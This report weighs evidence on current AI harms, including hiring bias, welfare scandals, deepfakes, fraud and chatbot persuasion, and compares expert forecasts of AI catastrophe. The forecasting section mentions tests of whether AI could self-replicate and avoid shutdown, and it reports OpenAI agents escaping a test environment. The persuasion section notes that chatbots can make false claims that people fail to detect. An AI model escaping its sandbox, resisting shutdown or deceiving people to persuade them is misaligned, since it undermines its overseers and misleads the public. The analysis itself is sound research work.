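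A two-point gap in acceptance rates matters more when a model accepts few people. If it accepts 50 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of the other, the ratio of the two rates is 0.96. If it accepts 5 and 3 per cent, the ratio is 0.6.

Gao and colleagues modelled their test on experiments that measured bias in human recruiters by sending invented applications to real employers. In the best known, from 2004, employers in Boston and Chicago called back about 9.7 per cent of applicants with White names and 6.5 per cent of those with Black names, a ratio of 0.67. A later experiment at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. An employer who replaced a biased model with human recruiters could therefore end up with hiring that was just as biased, or more so.

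These results concern general chatbots following one short instruction, but some hiring products rank applicants by how closely their CVs match the job advertisement. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three models in roughly that way and found that they favoured names associated with White people in 85 per cent of tests. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and how an employer uses it, so the only safe course is to test the actual product. Gao and colleagues also included only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence for a trend. They did not test for bias by age or disability, both of which are at issue in the most important lawsuit on the subject.

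### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, who is African American, is over 40 and has a disability, sued Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, in 2023. He says companies using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours. The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his claims of disparate impact proceed, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it to.

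In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 had done so by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In June 2026 she let claims about Black applicants, women and people over 40 go ahead under California law but dismissed one about Asian Americans, The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* reported. The plaintiffs have since asked to represent a class that could include millions of people. In November Workday asked Lin to deny the request and to break up the group of 15,000. The company argues that each employer sets up the software differently and that nobody has shown its tools scored most of the applications. Lin plans to hold a hearing on the class request in March.

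No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. The 15,000 people who joined believe it may have harmed them, but that doesn't show how many it did harm. Workday's point about how many applications its tools scored also matters for judging the scale. The company says it handled almost a million applications a day in 2024. If its tools scored a tenth of these and wrongly rejected one applicant in 1,000 because of age, they would have harmed about 100 people a day. At the same error rate, that number would be close to zero if the tools scored hardly any applications.

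Few such cases have been brought, perhaps because many applicants don't know that software screened them, according to experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. The US government is also less likely to bring them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes. This leaves private plaintiffs to obtain figures on how often the software does harm.

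### Software, officials and the Dutch benefits scandal

Government failures are better documented, because a parliament can demand documents. Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud in claiming childcare benefits and told them to repay the money, often tens of thousands of euros. Many fell into severe debt, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

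From 2013 the authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which claims officials should check. The model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials got no explanation for a high score, so they had little chance of noticing that the model was wrong.

Officials, not the model, demanded repayment. They read the law to mean that a small mistake, such as a missing signature, could cost a family its whole allowance for the year, and the highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019. Officials had also decided to use nationality as a risk factor, and had pursued parents for years before the model existed. The repayment rule ruined people, though the model can fairly be blamed for steering checks towards foreigners.

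Australia's Robodebt scheme did comparable damage without any machine learning. From 2015 the government used a program that divided a person's annual income evenly across the year and assumed that anyone whose reported fortnightly earnings differed from the average had been overpaid. Casual workers' earnings vary from week to week, so the assumption was often false. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

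Critics of AI often cite both scandals, which are good evidence that a state can harm a great many people by automating decisions carelessly. Much of what responsible deployment requires, such as a real way to appeal and a named person in charge, would have helped in either country. But the scandals are weaker evidence about AI in particular, because a law regulating only machine learning would not have covered Robodebt.

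### False information and elections

False information can do harm only if someone produces it (volume), people see it (exposure), some of them believe it (belief), and some of those act differently, for example by changing their vote (behaviour). AI has clearly increased the volume. But a million fake articles that nobody reads won't change an election, so the number of fakes is a poor measure of harm.

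Even when there is a lot of false information, exposure to it is usually concentrated among a few people. Grinberg and colleagues studied a sample of American Twitter users during the 2016 election, before generative AI was common, and found that 1 per cent of them accounted for 80 per cent of exposure to fake news sources. Most of these people were already strongly partisan, so there were few votes to change.

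Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and no evidence that any had affected a result. Many people had expected AI to disrupt elections that year, when about half the world's population lived in countries that voted. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the false information its fact-checkers identified around the year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan looked at 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

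These findings count against the predictions of 2023, but they can't rule out a small effect. Many things affect an election result, so without an experiment nobody could detect a half-point shift caused by deepfakes. Meta could count only what its fact-checkers had found, and it had an interest in reporting a low figure. The findings also mostly concern fake images, recordings and videos. A chatbot that argues with voters one at a time would leave far less evidence.

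Lawmakers have acted without waiting for better evidence. Curl and Rozenshtein report that more than half of US states have passed laws on deceptive AI-generated campaign material, and that federal courts have blocked California's and Hawaii's laws for threatening free speech. Curl and Rozenshtein also describe the "liar's dividend", a harm that can occur even if no fake fools anyone. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. It is hard to measure how often this works.

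### How persuasive chatbots are

The best evidence on how AI affects people's beliefs comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June and later extended. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI model about a nonpolitical topic.

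The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could earn up to £1,000 in prizes. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and AI shifted views by a further 4.6 points. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was clearly more persuasive than AI.

AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced almost 300 words at once. When researchers made them write as slowly and briefly as a person, the models did no better than debaters who had been coached using the AI that beat them. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false, which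 suggests that a dishonest campaign would lose little by letting its chatbot make things up.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

Most of the effect then faded. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned the participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment.

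These laboratory results are compatible with elections in which AI had little visible effect, because the experiments guaranteed exposure by paying participants to hold a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would do that for a political campaign. If a campaign persuaded one voter in 100 to do so, and each moved by 12.9 points, average agreement across the electorate would rise by about 0.13 points that day, and by 0.02 points after the effect had faded to 1.9. A company that tilted a chatbot used by half the electorate would already reach those voters. At 1.9 points per user, the lasting shift would average almost one point across the electorate, and people who used the chatbot every week might move further. This possibility is a better reason for concern than viral deepfakes, although nobody has shown that a company has done it, and the experiments measured agreement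 with policies rather than votes.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Fake sexual images do harm even if nobody believes they are real. In late 2025 and early 2026, large numbers of users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed.

MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly over 11 days. With the help of AI, the CCDH classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65 per cent) as sexualised, giving an estimated total of about 3 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* also cites a New York Times analysis that found at least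 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

The figure of 3 million refers to sexualised images, not victims. CCDH's definition of such images included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or establish who had consented. Some images may have shown people who asked for them or people who don't exist, and one victim could appear in hundreds.

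The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of about 23,000. An estimate based on 101 cases could be off by about a fifth by chance alone, so the total was probably between 19,000 and 28,000, if the classification was right. Even 19,000 would be more than 1,700 a day. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the total as "at least" 23,000, which presents a central estimate as a minimum.

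It is easier to show that AI caused this harm than most others, because the harm is the image itself and Grok made it. Some of these images might have appeared anyway, since apps for undressing people in photographs already existed, but those apps were not built into a major social network, with the results posted in public. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and said on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children were still public. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it.

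Regulators have been slow even here, where the evidence is strong and laws were already in place. Britain's regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January. In October Ofcom (2026) said it had gathered extensive evidence and would now determine whether X had broken the law. That month it also announced that Grok's owner had stopped British users from making pornography with the separate Grok app, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). A European Union ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in December, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had.

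### Fraud

The best official figures on AI-enabled fraud come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). It recorded more than 22,000 complaints involving AI for 2025, with losses of almost $900 million. That was about 4 per cent of total reported losses, which were nearly $21 billion.

The true share could be higher or lower. Many victims never complain, and a victim may not know that AI wrote the messages or cloned the voice on the phone. But a victim who wrongly suspects AI still adds to the total, and a fraud that involved AI might have succeeded without it. The press often cites a much larger figure, $40 billion a year in American losses by 2027, but this is a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte.

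Individual cases show that such fraud happens. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes. That year Heiding and colleagues tested what AI adds to fraud by sending deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. A generic email got 12 per cent of its recipients to click on a link, while emails that AI had tailored to each person got 54 per cent, the same as emails written by human experts, at a small fraction of the cost. If a personal email costs almost nothing, criminals can send one to people who were never worth an expert's time. AI therefore plausibly increases the number of frauds, but the FBI's totals do not show by how much.

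### Mental health and first jobs

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. That October OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't measure whether ChatGPT makes them better or worse, since many would have been suicidal anyway. In a four-week trial with 981 people, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers had assigned people to different kinds of conversation but not to different amounts of use, so lonely people may have used it more. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly gave about half of 210 adults with mental health problems access to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy,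 and their symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. Staff watched for emergencies during the trial, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a general chatbot used without such supervision. Both findings could be right, because a chatbot may help most distressed people a little and do terrible harm to a few, but a trial with a few hundred participants would be far too small to detect that harm.

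The evidence on young workers also conflicts. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to study jobs that AI can do much of, such as programming and customer service. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed, while older workers in the same jobs saw no similar fall. The comparison allowed for troubles that affected a whole company, but not for everything else that changed at the time. For example, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and rising interest rates may have led them to stop taking on beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records and found no effect of chatbots on pay or hours, ruling out an average change of more than about 2 per cent. Their study does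 not refute the American result, because it covered workers of all ages, most of whom already had jobs, and employers could be keeping their staff while recruiting fewer graduates. A fall in hiring for exposed jobs also does not show how many young people are out of work, since some will have found jobs elsewhere.

### Why incident databases cannot give rates

The number of entries in the AI Incident Database does not measure how dangerous AI has become. That would require a rate, the number of harmful events divided by the number of times people used the system. Airlines can report accidents per million flights because someone records every flight, but nobody records every decision by hiring software or every conversation with a chatbot.

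Without knowing how much AI was used, we can't tell from incident counts whether the risk per use rose or fell. Suppose an incident database gained 100 entries one year and 200 the next, while AI use grew fourfold. The number of incidents would have doubled, but the risk per use would have halved.

The numerator, the number of recorded incidents, is unreliable too. Entries depend largely on what journalists report, so a strange chatbot answer in English may be recorded while thousands of wrongly refused loans are not. When a subject becomes fashionable, reports of it can rise without any increase in the harm itself. Entries also differ enormously in size, since a single incident might be a car that scraped a wall or millions of sexualised images. Grey and Segerie write that individual and local AI harms affect anywhere from thousands to hundreds of thousands of people, a range wide enough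 to show how poorly the entries measure scale.

These catalogues are still useful for finding out what can go wrong, much as a doctor's report of one unusual case can alert others to a new disease. Estimating how often things go wrong would require companies to report both their failures and how much people use their systems, with everyone counting in the same way under common rules.

### How strong the evidence is for each harm

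The evidence is strongest for sexual deepfakes, because huge numbers of these images exist and AI clearly made them. There is also solid evidence that governments have discriminated against people and impoverished them through automated decisions, though much of the responsibility lies with officials and with software simpler than AI. AI-enabled fraud certainly happens, and it costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year in the United States if victims' reports are roughly right.

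Several other harms have a plausible mechanism but no good estimate of their size. Commercial hiring software may be rejecting many older or disabled applicants, but the public has almost no data to check this. Chatbots have so many users that they could harm thousands of people even if they worsened a mental crisis in only a small share of them. The loss of junior jobs is better documented because it appears in payroll records, but AI's role in it is unsettled. The effect of fakes on trust is even harder to isolate, because trust in the media and in politicians was falling in many countries long before AI could produce a convincing video.

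Some claims went further than the evidence. There was no sign in the 2024 elections of the flood of decisive deepfakes that many people had predicted. The claim that language models generally favour White applicants is also out of date, since most of the recent models that Gao and colleagues tested leaned slightly against them. Either claim could become true later, if persuasive chatbots reached enough voters or if developers trained their models differently.

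## What expert estimates of AI catastrophe show

Researchers can measure some present harms directly, for example by counting deepfakes or comparing the pass rates of job applicants. To estimate the risk of a future catastrophe, they ask experts and skilled forecasters how likely one is. Estimates for the years to 2030 range from one in 10,000 to more than one in five. Much of that variation comes from differences in the questions asked and in who answered them.

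### Near-term and catastrophic risks on one scale

Most surveys have covered the danger from AI as a whole. Saeri and colleagues asked about 24 separate risks, including discrimination, fraud, false information and weapons, so readers can compare existing harms with disasters that have not happened.

They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by 2030. The experts did this once on the assumption that companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks, and again on the assumption that they took "pragmatic" ones, meaning practical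 and cost-effective. These are the average chances of catastrophic harm for the five risks they rated most severe:

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

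"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a system acting against its developer's wishes. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both categories, so adding the two figures would count some disasters twice.

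GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers also warned against combining all the risks into one total. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. These risks overlap, and one disaster could set off another, so the survey does not support a combined figure that treats them as independent, which would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85 per cent or more.

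The paper's text gives no exact figure for catastrophic discrimination, only that the average estimate for each of the 24 risks was at least 5 per cent, even with pragmatic measures. The survey defines catastrophic discrimination as systemic oppression across the world. One expert gave this no chance, assigning 70 points to "substantial" and 30 to "severe". Another wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. At that rate, a huge number of separate decisions about jobs, loans and insurance would reach the survey's financial threshold for a catastrophe, $100 billion, in five years.

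The five risks in the table had almost the same average severity, from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so false information was rated nearly as severe as weapons. But average severity is a poor guide to expected harm, because it gives every step on the scale equal weight. Substantial harm, at level 3, means up to 99 deaths, while catastrophic harm, at level 5, means more than a million. A risk with an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm would score 3, the same as a risk certain to cause substantial harm, although its expected death toll would be thousands of times higher.

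### How far to trust the survey's percentages

Each percentage is an average of beliefs, not an observed frequency. An average can also hide sharp disagreement, and Saeri and colleagues say the experts disagreed most about how probable catastrophe was. If 80 of 100 experts said 5 per cent and the other 20 said 87.5 per cent, the average would be 21.5 per cent, a figure none of them gave. The confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, shows how much the average might change with a different panel of similar experts, not the range in which the true risk probably lies.

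The experts rated only risks in fields where they claimed expertise, which left just 34 of them for environmental harm. People who study a danger often do so because they think it is serious, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have been more worried than others. Some experts volunteered through a public form. A fifth of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues took part.

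One question helps check whether weapons and cyberattacks ranked highly only because weapons specialists rated them. It let every expert choose, from the full list, the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts, compared with 22.1 per cent for large-scale disinformation and surveillance and 21.6 per cent for dangerous capabilities. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5 per cent. The high ranking was therefore not due only to the specialists, though most experts left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three.

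The answer format may also have raised the figures. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide probability among categories tend to spread it too evenly. With five levels, a completely even spread would put 20 per cent on catastrophe. The experts did not spread it completely evenly, since their average severity would then have been 3 for every risk. But someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was one in 1,000 would have had to give that level a tenth of a point, which few people would think of doing.

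The fall from about 21 to 12 per cent with pragmatic measures is encouraging but hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues did not define the measures, so one expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another an international treaty. They also point out that a risk with a high initial estimate has more room to fall. They did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so the survey cannot show where more funding would do the most good.

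### The persuasion tournament

A footnote in the same paper cites much lower estimates, of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, for a different event, in which AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030. Even the higher estimate is about a sixtieth of the survey's figure for dangerous capabilities, though the difference in thresholds must account for part of the gap. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with those of forecasting websites to within a factor of ten, but that is a loose test, because a tenfold error would turn 21.5 per cent into about 2 per cent.

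The lower estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and then revised them, with prizes for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. These were the median answers on AI:

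| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Four months of discussion brought the two groups hardly any closer. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups thought biological threats less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Amodei could accept this ranking, because a pathogen that killed several million people would still fall far short of the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe.

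Superforecasters' records are a reason to take them seriously, but they earned those records on questions that were usually resolved within a year or two. When the institute later checked the tournament's short-term forecasts, it found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance by then, and experts 8.6 per cent. People with better short-term forecasts were not consistently more or less worried about the long term, so the check does not show which group to believe about catastrophe. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are poor evidence of what the same people would say now.

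### Two months of structured debate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a second attempt to explain the disagreement. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. After debating the risk, the concerned group, all experts on the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

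Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that a leading AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a result might do so little to reduce disagreement. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and thinks a system has a 60 per cent chance of showing these abilities. She would move to 25 per cent if it did and 12.5 per cent if it did not. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12 per cent thinks the chance is only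 10 per cent, and would move to 0.75 per cent if it happened and 0.05 per cent if it did not. If a system did show these abilities, both would become more worried, but the gap between them would grow from about 20 points to 24.

The question was also hard to define. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader asked whether a system would have to break into secure computing clusters and run across many of them, which would normally take a team of engineers. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why such details matter. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, which sounds like part of what the forecasters had in mind, but the escape does not show that the agents could have kept running despite OpenAI's efforts to stop them.

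The groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of outcomes. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This result, highlighted in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), suggests that many of the sceptics were more doubtful that the danger would come quickly than that it was possible. They tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that people would have time to respond, as Richards and colleagues do in their argument about checkpoints.

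### Forecasts of an epidemic caused by people

Forecasts of a particular disaster are easier to compare with evidence. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports how likely 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters thought a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people would be. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on paper. It fell to about 0.4 per cent if governments also required checks on DNA orders and developers kept the models closed and well protected.

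By the time the study appeared, tests had shown that a model could already match such a team. But when the Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed 77 forecasters for its study of the Active Site laboratory trial, their median for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, although one might have expected the test results to move it closer to 1.5 per cent. This suggests caution about what people say they would believe if AI passed a certain test. It does not prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the panel was different and included more superforecasters.

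Estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the 77 forecasters put the chance at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, which is 200 times as high. After learning that AI had not clearly helped beginners in the laboratory, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2 per cent, and the range of views narrowed considerably. Evidence about one well-defined task seems to have reduced disagreement more than months of argument about AI in general.

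The forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory trial. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, with a median forecast that 40 per cent of the beginners using AI would complete the central tasks. Superforecasters predicted 16 per cent, and the actual figure was 5.2 per cent. In the earlier tournament, people had underestimated how well AI would do in a mathematics competition, so no simple correction, such as doubling every forecast about AI, would have improved both sets of forecasts.

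*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead builds an estimate from separate assumptions. In its scenario, AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Anyone who thinks that figure is too high, or doubts that AI will help so many graduates, can change the assumption and recalculate. Eleven reviewers reached similar medians, though all were very uncertain.

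### The objection that the numbers are false precision

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such probabilities. They contrast AI with risks that people can estimate properly. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. For an AI catastrophe there are no similar past cases and no accepted theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the percentages as little more than guesses.

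It is hard to judge forecasters by their record when the chances they give are small. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none happens. Even if 1 per cent were right, that would happen 37 per cent of the time. About 300 such forecasts would have to pass without a disaster before 1 per cent began to look too high. Nobody has made and checked that many comparable forecasts about AI catastrophes.

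Narayanan and Kapoor add in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that forecasters often have to ask about something less important to get a clear question. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when machines will match human intelligence. The answer depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, so the forecasters' 95 per cent chance of this by 2040 is weak evidence about AI's effect on the world.

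The wording of a question also affects the estimates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, giving different versions of a question to different people. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 per cent. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent. The more specific event cannot be more likely than the general one that includes it, so at least some of these answers cannot be careful estimates.

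The Breakthrough Journal published a related criticism in November 2026. The critics, who have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental collapse, want people to examine how a disaster would happen before accepting "seemingly precise" claims about its probability. They also object to the focus on extinction, citing a RAND study that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people. Their criticism is a good reason to ask about specific disasters, as the studies of epidemics do, but not to avoid probabilities, because someone who has traced every step towards a disaster still needs to judge how likely each step is.

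Some surveys ask about policy instead of probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But a person could support that whether they think the chance of disaster is 1 per cent or 50 per cent, so the result is even less informative about the size of the risk than probability estimates are.

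Experts who decline to give a number still make judgements about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have not tried to quantify probabilities, but also that their essay describes what they see as the median outcome. That claim does not settle how likely a catastrophe is. Someone could agree that AI will most likely turn out to be a normal technology and still think there is a 10 per cent chance that it will not.

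Governments make such judgements when they accept or reject a safety measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checks on DNA orders would cost $100 million a year and prevent half of all epidemics that would each cost $1 trillion. If money were the only consideration, the checks would be worth having if the yearly chance of such an epidemic was above 0.02 per cent. A government that rejected them on grounds of cost would be acting as if the chance was lower, even if it had never written down a figure. The median forecaster in the institute's latest study put the chance at 0.2 per cent, while at least a quarter of the original panel put it well below 0.02 per cent. On these numbers, the checks would be worth having whether the true figure was 0.2 or 0.3 per cent, but not if the most sceptical quarter was right.

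## How each side weighs uncertain catastrophe against measured harm

The calculation about DNA checks assumed that a government should act whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Some people reject that rule because they want extra precautions against the worst outcome, others because they want proof of danger before any restriction, and others because they think governments have a duty to help people already wronged first. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do first.

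### Expected value

Imagine a government that can afford only one of two programmes. One would reduce the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic that would kill 10 million people and has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening in any year. The expected toll is

0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 deaths a year,

so a programme that cut the chance by a tenth would save 1,000 lives a year in expectation. The other programme would repair faulty AI systems in hospitals and welfare offices, and would save 500 lives a year with near certainty. By expected value, the government should pay for the pandemic programme.

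The ranking flips if the true chance of the pandemic is below 0.05 per cent. It also flips if 0.1 per cent is right but the programme cuts the chance by less than a twentieth. This is how many lives the pandemic programme would save each year under different assumptions:

| Yearly chance of the pandemic | Programme cuts it by 1% | By 10% | By 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
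| 1% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

Nobody can measure either number well. A pandemic with a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent would happen about once in 1,000 years, or once in 1,100 with the programme, so experience would not show whether the programme worked. Forecasts vary too widely to settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of a human-caused epidemic from 77 people. If those forecasts applied to this pandemic, the programme would save at most 50 lives a year based on the most sceptical quarter of them, and at least 10,000 based on the most worried quarter.

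Doubt about the danger does not by itself favour the hospital programme. Someone might think it 90 per cent likely that the pandemic is impossible, and 10 per cent likely that it has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The average annual risk is still 0.1 per cent, so the expected toll remains 10,000. But the pandemic-prevention programme could backfire, for instance by drawing attention to a method of attack. If it had a two-thirds chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a one-third chance of raising it by a tenth, it would save only about 333 lives a year in expectation.

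Counting deaths also leaves out most near-term harm. Suppose the second programme saved 50,000 families a year from a wrongful demand for money, like those in the Dutch benefits scandal. Measurement can't settle how many such demands are as bad as one death, but anyone who puts the number at 100 would add 500 to the programme's total and rate the two programmes equally.

### Counting only people alive today

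Critics often associate the fear of catastrophe with longtermism. This matters because if a calculation includes everyone who might ever live, extinction is so great a loss that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any present harm. Extinction then ranks first almost regardless of the evidence, which is a good reason to distrust the ranking.

However, the pandemic example counts only people already born, and the case for taking larger disasters seriously does not depend on counting future people either. The superforecasters gave a 0.01 per cent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. Even that comes to 80,000 expected deaths, or about 10,000 a year over the eight years from the 2022 tournament. The AI experts' higher figure implies about 350,000 a year. Nearly all the victims would be people alive now. These estimates are only beliefs, and a forecaster who thought the danger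 negligible may have written 0.01 per cent because it was a conveniently small number.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, also base their argument on the near future. They assume there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will bring a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Someone who cares only about people living today can accept this assumption.

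Leaving out future generations changes which disasters deserve the most attention. Extinction would then be about ten times as bad as the death of a tenth of humanity, instead of incomparably worse, so the smaller disaster has the larger expected toll if it is more than ten times as likely.

### Precaution and its costs

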